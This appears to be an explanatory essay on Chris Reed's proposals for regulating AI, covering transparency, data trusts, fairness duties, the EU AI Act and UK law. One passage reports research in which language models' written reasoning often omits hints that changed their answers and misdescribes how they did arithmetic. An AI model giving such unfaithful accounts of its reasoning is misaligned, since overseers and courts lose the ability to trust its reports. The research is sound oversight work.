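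Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan. If the software is a decision tree, it works through a series of questions, such as whether the applicant has a job or has missed any payments, and each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The bank can publish the whole tree before anyone applies. A neural network instead puts the applicant's details through layers of calculations, using numbers set during training on earlier loans. The bank can inspect every number and still not find a reason that a person would understand.

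If the law required ex ante transparency, the bank could not use the neural network, even if it predicted repayment more accurately. Reed wrote that such a requirement "can limit the use" of neural networks. Black and Murray, discussing his article, say it would in effect prohibit them. If a network continues to learn, an explanation given at the start may also soon be out of date.

Ex post transparency does not require anyone to understand the numbers. If a rejected loan applicant complains, an expert can re-enter the same details to check that the software still refuses the loan, then change one detail, such as the address, to see whether the answer changes. If it does, a court can ask why the address mattered and whether the software was using it as a substitute for race.

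Reed thought this would be enough where the main aim was to compensate people for wrong decisions. He would demand an explanation in advance only if the AI put fundamental rights at risk or if society needed reassurance that it was safe.

One of his cases was a model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s hoped to identify low-risk patients whom hospitals could treat at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk of death. Asthma actually made pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment.

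A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same mistaken rule, or others that nobody had noticed. Reed would require an explanation in advance in a case like this. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the mistake, because asthmatics had survived more often in those records. Someone with medical knowledge had to see the rule to recognise that it was wrong.

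By contrast, Reed did not think anyone needed to explain in advance how FLARM, a collision-warning system used mainly in gliders, decided when to warn a pilot. Each device broadcasts its aircraft's position and expected path by radio and calculates whether another aircraft is on a collision course.

One reason to treat the cases differently is that a FLARM warning adds to the pilot's own lookout, while a low pneumonia score could deprive a patient of care they would otherwise have received. This distinction would weaken if pilots came to rely on the device and stopped looking. The seriousness of the harm cannot explain the difference, since a mid-air collision is likely to kill people.

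The pneumonia case also suggests that a system can sometimes be explainable without being less accurate. Caruana and colleagues went on to build a model that showed the effect of each factor, so that doctors could find and correct the asthma rule. It was about as accurate as the best alternatives they tested. In cases like that, requiring an explanation of the system in advance would rule out neural networks but do patients little harm. The loss of accuracy would probably be greater for tasks such as recognising speech or images, where neural networks had a much clearer advantage.

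In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz draws a distinction close to Reed's, between transparency before a system is deployed and the ability to interpret its results afterwards. She uses this distinction to work out when doctors may, must or must not rely on the system.

### The committee's stricter standard

The House of Lords committee published its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018 (UK Parliament, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee*, 2018). The committee agreed with much of Reed's view on regulation. Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK* notes that it saw no need for an AI regulator. The report quotes Reed's definitions of the two kinds of transparency and accepts that full technical transparency may be impossible for some systems. In safety-critical fields, however, the committee wanted regulators to have the power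 to insist on more transparent AI, even if it was less accurate.

The committee also set a stricter general standard than Reed's. It would accept an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life only if the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for the decisions it will take. Reed quoted this standard in his article, Reed (2018), *How Should we Regulate AI?*. According to the university's record, the Royal Society's journal accepted the article thirteen days after the committee reported.

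The two standards lead to different results for a self-driving car controlled by a neural network. Under the committee's standard, the manufacturer could not put the car on the road until it could explain how the car would make its decisions. Reed would allow the car if investigators could work out the cause of a crash afterwards and society was convinced that the car was safer than a human driver. His approach is preferable if the car really is safer, because people would die in avoidable accidents while the manufacturer tried to produce an explanation.

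Experts from the University of Edinburgh told the committee that regulators could instead license critical systems that passed standardised tests, regardless of how they worked inside. This would suit the car, which a regulator can test on the road. It would be less reliable for the pneumonia model unless the test's designers already suspected the error.

Reed's standard is broader than it first appears, because almost any important use of AI might be one where "society needs reassuring". Yeung and Weller argue that the public is unlikely to trust machine-learning systems unless developers address transparency as well as reliability and fairness. If they are right, Reed's exception could cover much of what the committee had in mind. In his article, Reed leaves existing regulators and Parliament to decide, one activity at a time, when the public needs reassurance.

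### What a court can do with an explanation

Buiten cites Reed's article and agrees that the need for an explanation depends on who will use it and for what. She is less confident than Reed that explanations will help courts. She distinguishes between disclosing the data that went into a system, disclosing how the system turns data into decisions, and examining its results. The results are of limited use in a negligence case, because only evidence about the data and the decision process can show what the developer did wrong.

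Judges would need some technical knowledge to follow this evidence, and the developer's experts would probably understand it better than anyone else in the courtroom. Lawyers cannot ask an algorithm to clarify an answer, as they could a human witness, if it was not designed to explain itself. Buiten concludes that developers would have to know from the outset what a court might want to learn. This undermines Reed's view that explanations after the event are cheap, because developers would incur some of the cost while building the system.

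She also identifies drawbacks to requiring explanations. Engineers have to spend time on them, the system may become less accurate, the developer may have to reveal trade secrets, and the requirement may burden small companies most. She accepts that these drawbacks may be justified where a decision greatly affects someone.

Explanation is not always the best remedy for discrimination. Removing race from a system's data does not prevent discrimination if the system can infer race from an address. Buiten suggests that courts could instead examine the pattern of results. In some American employment cases, an employer must justify its process if statistics show that it disproportionately excludes one group. A rejected applicant could use that rule without understanding the software. Reed would demand ex ante transparency where AI threatens fundamental rights, but shifting the burden of proof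 might protect those rights better.

Edwards and Veale (2018) warn in *Enslaving the Algorithm* of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives people the illusion of a remedy. For example, learning why a bank refused a loan does not get the applicant the loan. Reed's approach avoids the worst of this problem because he treats explanations as evidence for a legal claim, not as a remedy. But his approach helps only people who have a claim and can afford to bring it.

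### Can AI decisions be explained and repeated?

Reed assumed that researchers would get better at explaining neural networks, and they have, though unevenly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a language model, a neural network that generates text, arrived at particular answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first identified Texas and then Austin. They checked this by replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California, and it answered Sacramento. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

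The same research gives a reason not to rely on a model's own explanation of how it reached an answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. But internally it had estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' written reasoning disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added hints to exam questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date, but a court should still not accept a model's account of its own decision without independent evidence.

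Ex post transparency also depends on being able to repeat the decision. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, using settings that should have made it always choose the most likely next word, and received 80 different answers. The system processed requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changed the rounding in its calculations and could change which word it chose. After he rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were the same.

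Reed's method can therefore still work, but a record of the inputs is not enough. The developer also has to keep the exact version of the model and its settings, and make sure the calculations are repeatable. If the system searched the web before deciding, the developer needs a copy of what it found, because the pages may have changed.

Somebody has to require these records before anything goes wrong. Insurers might do so, much as Reed expected them to put pressure on car developers. Where there is no insurer, or the developer bears little of the loss, a legal duty to keep records would probably be necessary.

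### Waiting, and what the internet taught

Reed concludes in his article that "masterly inactivity" is likely to produce a better long-term result than a rush to regulate in ignorance. Under this approach, courts and existing regulators would continue to apply the law, with small changes where AI makes it hard to use. Parliament should pass new rules where AI clearly creates a risk that current law cannot handle adequately, and he accepts that a few activities need rules before they can begin.

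Black and Murray partly agree with Reed. They think existing regulators should deal with AI in the fields they already cover, and that Reed's rules on transparency amount to risk-based regulation. They sort risks by whether they fall on individuals or on a whole system, and by whether money can make up for the harm.

| Type of risk | Usual form of regulation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals may suffer harm that money can put right | Liability after the event | Negligence, product liability |
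| Individuals may suffer harm serious enough to justify more caution | Authorisation of the provider | Financial services |
| Individuals may suffer harm that money cannot put right | Licensing and continued monitoring | Medicines |
| A whole system may fail, but compensation is possible | Rules in advance, as well as compensation | Payment systems |
| A whole system may fail and compensation is not possible | Strict control of development and use | Nuclear power, aviation |

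The scheme raises a problem for Reed's treatment of self-driving cars. He thought an explanation after an accident was enough because insurance could compensate for the harm. But money cannot compensate someone who has died, so the scheme would put the cars closer to medicines. Black and Murray observe that states were already treating the cars this way, since none allowed unregulated testing on public roads. Reed could reply that he too expected society to control the cars' safety before allowing them, and that licensing need not depend on an explanation.

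Black and Murray disagreed with him more fundamentally about waiting to regulate. In their account, governments in the 1990s dealt with particular harms online, such as copyright infringement and hate speech, but did not regulate the structure of the market. By about 2010 a few companies were using their own contracts to control much of what people did online, and governments then hurried to make those companies police their users. Black and Murray warned that the same thing would happen with AI if governments let its regulation drift for another five to ten years.

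Reed had studied the same period and concluded that lawmakers acted too soon. His conclusion is compatible with Black and Murray's, because a government can pass badly designed laws about signatures and databases while ignoring the growing power of search engines and social networks. Black and Murray do not say which early law would have prevented that concentration of power, and a statute written in 1996 would probably have addressed the companies that were dominant then. Still, they identify a risk that Reed's article underestimates. While lawmakers wait to see how people use a technology, its largest suppliers may become so powerful that they are much harder to regulate later.

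Black and Murray also doubted that existing law would fill the gap in the meantime. Separate regulators could produce overlapping and conflicting rules, and many lacked the expertise to assess AI. Claims by individuals are often less effective than enforcement by a public body. Companies were offering voluntary codes of ethics, but Black and Murray expected a company to put its legal and commercial duties first whenever these conflicted with the code.

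According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the UK has since taken a distinctive path: it has been less cautious than the EU but more willing than the US to address risks.

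## From data trusts to a proposed law on fair AI decisions, 2019 to 2026

In 2018 Reed focused mainly on how courts could examine an AI decision after it had gone wrong. His next project dealt with the data that AI systems learn from. In February 2019 he and Irene Ng published *Data Trusts as an AI Governance Mechanism*, their response to a consultation by Singapore's data protection regulator on a draft framework for governing AI.

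The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, defines a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti recommended data trusts in a 2017 review for the UK government. They wanted organisations that hold useful data to share it with those that could use it to develop AI.

One of the ODI's three pilot projects concerned food waste. Suppose 100 food companies want to pool their sales records so that software can predict what will go unsold. None of them wants its rivals to see its sales, and some of the records identify customers. If every company signed a separate agreement with every other, there would be 4,950 agreements. Reed made the same point about 100 companies in a comment to the Financial Times, reproduced in Queen Mary University of London's *Data trusts raise questions on privacy and governance*. With a data trust,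 each company needs only one agreement, with the trust.

### Who owes duties in a data trust

A data trust does not have to be a trust in the legal sense. In *Introducing Data Trusts* (2019), written for the Society for Computers and Law, the solicitor Emily Barwell describes five possible forms: a traditional trust, a set of contracts, a company, a scheme run under a public regulator, and a community interest company, which is a business with a social purpose. Reed and Ng concluded that only the set of contracts and the company were likely to be legally suitable.

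Reed had also worked on the ODI's legal report on data trusts, with the law firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons. That report rejected the traditional trust, in which trustees hold property and must use it for the beneficiaries. Trustees could not let researchers use the data for the public good unless the beneficiaries gained too, and companies would hesitate to become trustees if they had to give up any profit. Barwell added that English law does not treat information as property, so the trustees would have nothing to hold.

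Lau, Penner and Wong (2020), in *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts*, thought these worries misguided because a trustee can also be a beneficiary and can make authorised profits, and because useful research counts as a charitable purpose. They are right about profits, since the ODI report accepted that the trust deed could allow them. Their answer works less well for a data trust meant to serve both companies and the public, because a private trust has to put its beneficiaries first and a charitable trust cannot pursue private purposes.

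The other forms have weaknesses too. Contracts bind the companies that sign them, but they do not necessarily create an independent steward to enforce the rules, and they become hard to manage when members keep joining and leaving. A company can act as steward through its directors, but their legal duties to the company may conflict with the data trust's aims. Reed and Ng therefore preferred a mixture. In the food example, a company would oversee the data and sign a contract with each business that supplied or used it. Users would owe the company a duty to use the data only as permitted, and the company would owe suppliers a duty to look after their data.

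The shoppers in the sales records would not be parties to any of these contracts. Reed and Ng wanted some regulatory oversight and audit so consumers could be confident that organisations were using the data appropriately.

Such a body could influence AI developers because it would control data they need. It could refuse access to a developer with poor safeguards, or allow one use of the data and forbid another. But it could not ensure that the resulting system treated people fairly. For example, a bank's loan records may be accurate, lawfully obtained and carefully stored, and still contain thirty years of prejudiced decisions that the software could copy.

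### Outcome and procedural fairness

Reed took up that problem during a sabbatical. The notice for his first seminar, Queen Mary University of London's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that law never defines fairness or reasonableness because it assumes people already share an understanding of them. A judge can tell a bank to act fairly and expect its managers to know roughly what that means, but a software developer has to turn the word into data, measurements and tests.

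Reed (2022) offered what he called first thoughts at the seminar, in *Open-textured regulatory obligations for AI*. He assumed that lawmakers would want AI to make decisions at least as well as people do, and so to meet the same broad standards. He began with fairness because it was possibly the hardest of these standards.

Procedural fairness concerns how someone makes a decision: whether they have the necessary facts, are impartial, and give the person affected a chance to put their case. Reed thought the law defined this fairly well and that developers could build it into AI quite easily. Giving people a chance to put their case may be harder than he suggested. An online loan form may include a question about missed payments but no place for an applicant to explain that they were in hospital at the time.

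Reed drew on philosophy and social science to describe outcome fairness as a matter of how decisions share out money, jobs, medical treatment and other opportunities. People generally expect equal treatment, but also accept that some individuals deserve more. They may base this on ability, effort, past choices, disadvantage or, in some societies, social status. Their reasons also change with circumstances. In good times people may think hard work is a better reason than poverty for giving someone more, but in a famine they may think the opposite.

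Reed also noted that people judge fairness by comparison. A rejected job applicant usually knows how the employer treated them, but not how it treated everyone else. They may therefore rely on the procedure as evidence that the outcome was fair. An employer could abuse this by giving rejected applicants a courteous hearing to make a biased system more acceptable.

Reed developed these ideas into a book, *AI Fairness and Beyond*, which Hart published in August 2024 and reissued in paperback in January 2026. He argues that regulation should aim to make AI decisions match the human conception of fairness, by which he means a combined judgement about outcome and procedure that depends on context and is ultimately an emotional response. His reason follows from his earlier work on obedience to law. A certificate that the software passed a mathematical test is unlikely to persuade people to accept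 a decision they feel is unfair.

One objection is that people disagree about fairness. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness, justice and equality as contested ideas that people may agree on in the abstract but disagree about in practice. Reed had accepted in 2022 that fairness norms vary between cultures, and asked whether it was enough for most of the people affected to consider a decision fair. If that were enough, a system could satisfy the majority by treating a minority badly. He partly answered this by saying that the law needs fundamental rights because people do not follow their own fairness norms well enough. A regulator would then have to treat discrimination law as a minimum standard, whatever the majority felt.

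### Why equal figures may not be fair

Computer scientists often measure fairness by comparing groups. In 2022 Reed gave the example of a system that scores job applications and selects people for interview. It selects 18% of white applicants and 16% of non-white applicants, but 24% of men and 10% of women. The system looks almost fair by race and very unfair by sex. An employer that changes the scores to help women may alter the racial balance, and it cannot work out from the figures which inequality matters more.

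Equal figures for groups can also conflict with equal treatment of individuals. In an invented example, a lender can make 100 loans and has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its software sorts the applicants into those with a 90% chance of repaying and those with a 60% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 90% chance of repaying | 60 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 60% chance of repaying | 40 | 60 |
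| Loans if the lender considers only the chance of repayment | 60 | 40 |
| Loans if both groups must have the same approval rate | 50 | 50 |

If the lender considers only the chance of repayment, it treats everyone with the same prediction alike, but approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. To make the rates equal, it has to refuse ten people in group A with a 90% chance of repaying and lend to ten people in group B with a 60% chance. It can then expect 87 borrowers to repay instead of 90. The ten people it refused can complain that it lent to people less likely to repay.

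Applicants in group B could reasonably reply that if banks refused to serve them in the past, they may have had no chance to build up a credit history, and the prediction may partly measure that disadvantage. Reed asked a similar question about education, whether a high score should count for more if it comes from someone who had less schooling. More accurate software would not settle this, because the lender has to decide what makes someone deserve a loan.

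Reed's book finds a serious mismatch between how technologists and other people think about fairness. The example suggests that this mismatch is difficult to correct because a developer can satisfy either rule exactly and people may still reasonably consider the result unfair.

### A duty to explain and justify

In 2022 Reed considered several ways of regulating fairness. A duty to achieve fair decisions would need a very detailed list of factors, and he feared developers would complete the list without trying to understand fairness. A duty to use care and skill would be more flexible, with guidelines that regulators updated regularly. Singapore's approach sets broad objectives and expects good practice throughout development, but Reed was unsure it would work in a different culture.

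The book instead makes the AI community responsible for explaining and justifying what it has done to achieve fairness. The regulator or court then considers how well the explanation deals with that particular system's risks, and whether the system works as promised in the explanation.

This duty applies to the people who develop AI and the people who use it to make decisions. Unlike the ex ante transparency that Reed discussed in 2018, it does not require the developer to describe how a neural network turns an application into an answer. Reed said in 2022 that looking for an AI's "reasoning" tends to miss the point, because machine learning matches patterns, and that training and testing matter more. A developer can explain the training and testing even if nobody can follow the calculations.

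For example, a bank that builds its own system for deciding on loans would have to say, before using it, what it counts as a good reason to lend, which data it used and what unfairness it expects. It might find that postcodes act as a substitute for race, and that the system scores recent immigrants badly because they have short credit histories. It could remove the postcodes, test the results again, and promise that an employee will look at every application from someone with a short credit history.

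A regulator could then criticise the bank if its explanation was inadequate, for example because it never considered people whose disability had interrupted their work. It could also criticise the bank if the explanation was good but the bank had stopped the promised checks to save money. If the bank had anticipated the risk sensibly and kept its promises, a single unfair decision would be a weaker reason for a penalty. The applicant would still need some way to have the decision corrected.

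Review and appeal are therefore an important part of the model. Reed pointed out in 2022 that human reviewers could be held to the same fairness obligations as other human decision-makers. But review is slow and expensive, he added, and it would be better if the AI decided fairly in the first place. The bank could also use appeals to improve its system. If reviewers kept overturning refusals of recent immigrants, the bank would know that its explanation had underestimated the problem.

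The details must vary by sector, because different factors matter for a loan than for a hospital bed. Existing regulators could supply many of them. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, already requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and could specify what a lender's explanation must cover.

Reed opposed a general AI regulator in 2017, and a duty to explain does not require one where a sector already has a capable regulator. Recruitment is more difficult. The Equality and Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination and the Information Commissioner with personal data, but neither has a general power to decide whether an employer chose fairly between two applicants. Parliament would have to extend one regulator's powers or create a new body.

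Generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, makes it harder to decide who should explain the risk. Suppose an employer asks a general-purpose language model to rank job applications. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model but not what the job requires. The employer knows what the job requires but has probably never seen the training data, so each could explain only part of the risk. The employer could submit the same application under different names and compare the rankings. It would have to do this many times, because these models may answer the same request differently, and repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

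The model's main weakness is that it rewards good explanations. A large company can pay lawyers to write a persuasive one, and a regulator with few technical staff may not notice what it omits. Comparing the explanation with how the system actually operates is a useful safeguard only if the regulator can obtain records and run its own tests. The regularly updated guidelines that Reed considered in 2022 could also accumulate, as data protection guidance did.

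### How far Reed had moved from waiting

In 2018 Reed had advised adding rules one activity at a time, but in the book he proposed a new duty that could apply to any activity in which AI makes decisions about people, such as lending, recruitment or medicine.

The change is smaller than it appears. In 2018 Reed already wanted explanations in advance where AI put fundamental rights at risk, and many decisions about jobs and loans put those rights at risk. His objection about unknown risks hardly applies here, because unfair decisions were already a well-known problem. The duty also follows his earlier advice on drafting and leaves the meaning of fairness to develop case by case, as English law usually does.

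In his Law Gazette review, *AI Fairness and Beyond*, James Wilson gave the book three stars out of five and called it authoritative. He doubted that regulation was the best way to control AI, because legislation is slow and usually stops at national borders, while companies can offer AI services across them. He suggested international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps with independent certification, because they can draw on more experts and may win wider acceptance. He acknowledged that they lack an equivalent means of enforcement.

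Reed's model could supply the enforcement. A bank could use the standard to organise its work and cite its certificate in its explanation, and the regulator could penalise the bank if it did not do what it had promised. The certificate should not be enough by itself, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and a well-managed bank may still choose an unfair reason for refusing loans. The border problem is also less serious when the duty covers users. The regulator can still act against a British bank that buys software from abroad, and the bank can refuse to buy from a supplier that withholds information it needs.

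Wilson also thought that opening code to scrutiny was arguably the most important safeguard, although intellectual property rights might prevent it. With machine learning, an investigator could learn little about fairness from the code alone, because the same program can produce a fair or an unfair lending system depending on the loans it learns from. The investigator would also need the data and test results.

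### The EU's law and the UK's lack of one

The EU already had an AI law, the AI Act, when Reed's book appeared. According to *Individual Safeguards in the Era of AI*, a European Commission expert group had chosen four ethical principles, including fairness, and the Act took shape within the framework they formed. In November 2024 Reed gave a talk on why the Act would not solve the problem of turning such principles into regulation (Queen Mary University of London, *Translating Ethics into AI Regulation*, 2024).

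The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes its heaviest duties on systems it lists as high-risk, including those used to recruit staff or assess creditworthiness. Suppliers of high-risk systems must identify and reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Much of this resembles what Reed's bank would have to do. But the Act does not impose a general duty to make fair decisions, and its high-risk list has gaps. The list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, for example, but not for car insurance. A duty covering all AI decisions about people would also protect drivers.

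The Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If a bank relies on a high-risk system to refuse a loan, and the refusal significantly affects the applicant in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the bank to explain AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right helps one person after a refusal, whereas Reed's duty requires the bank to justify the whole system even if nobody complains. This matters because rejected applicants may not suspect that anything was wrong.

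The EU has had trouble keeping to its timetable. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and those for most high-risk systems were due a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package to refine, simplify and realign parts of the Act, according to CMS's *2025 article archive* (2025). It would postpone the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The delay partly supports Reed's earlier warning about detailed laws written in advance, since companies were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply.

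The UK has no comparable statute. In the 2024 King's Speech, the government promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them by June 2026, when the House of Lords debated AI. The 2026 King's Speech did not mention an AI bill. In the debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, Lord Holmes called for a law covering every sector. He said that AI was rejecting young job applicants who did not know it was involved and would have little redress if they did. Lord Harper opposed a single regulator and preferred a short act requiring existing regulators to apply a set of principles.

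Reed's proposal could fit within Lord Harper's short act, with a duty to explain as one of the principles. It would also help Lord Holmes's job applicants if a regulator had the power to examine employers' explanations. At a forum at Queen Mary in July 2025, the lawyer Raj Shah said that the UK lacked the transparency duties in the EU's Act, as Barrio (2025) reports in *Shaping the Shape-Shifters*.

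British law does provide some protection after a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced an abandoned data protection bill (SCL, *Policy Forum 2025*, 2025), requires safeguards when an organisation makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means. The person must be able to get information about the decision, challenge it and have a human intervene. These safeguards resemble the review stage of Reed's model, but they do not require the organisation to justify the fairness of its system before using it. Meanwhile, according to CMS (2026), the October 2026 Budget continued the spread of AI across public services and included £700 million in funding initiatives for AI projects.
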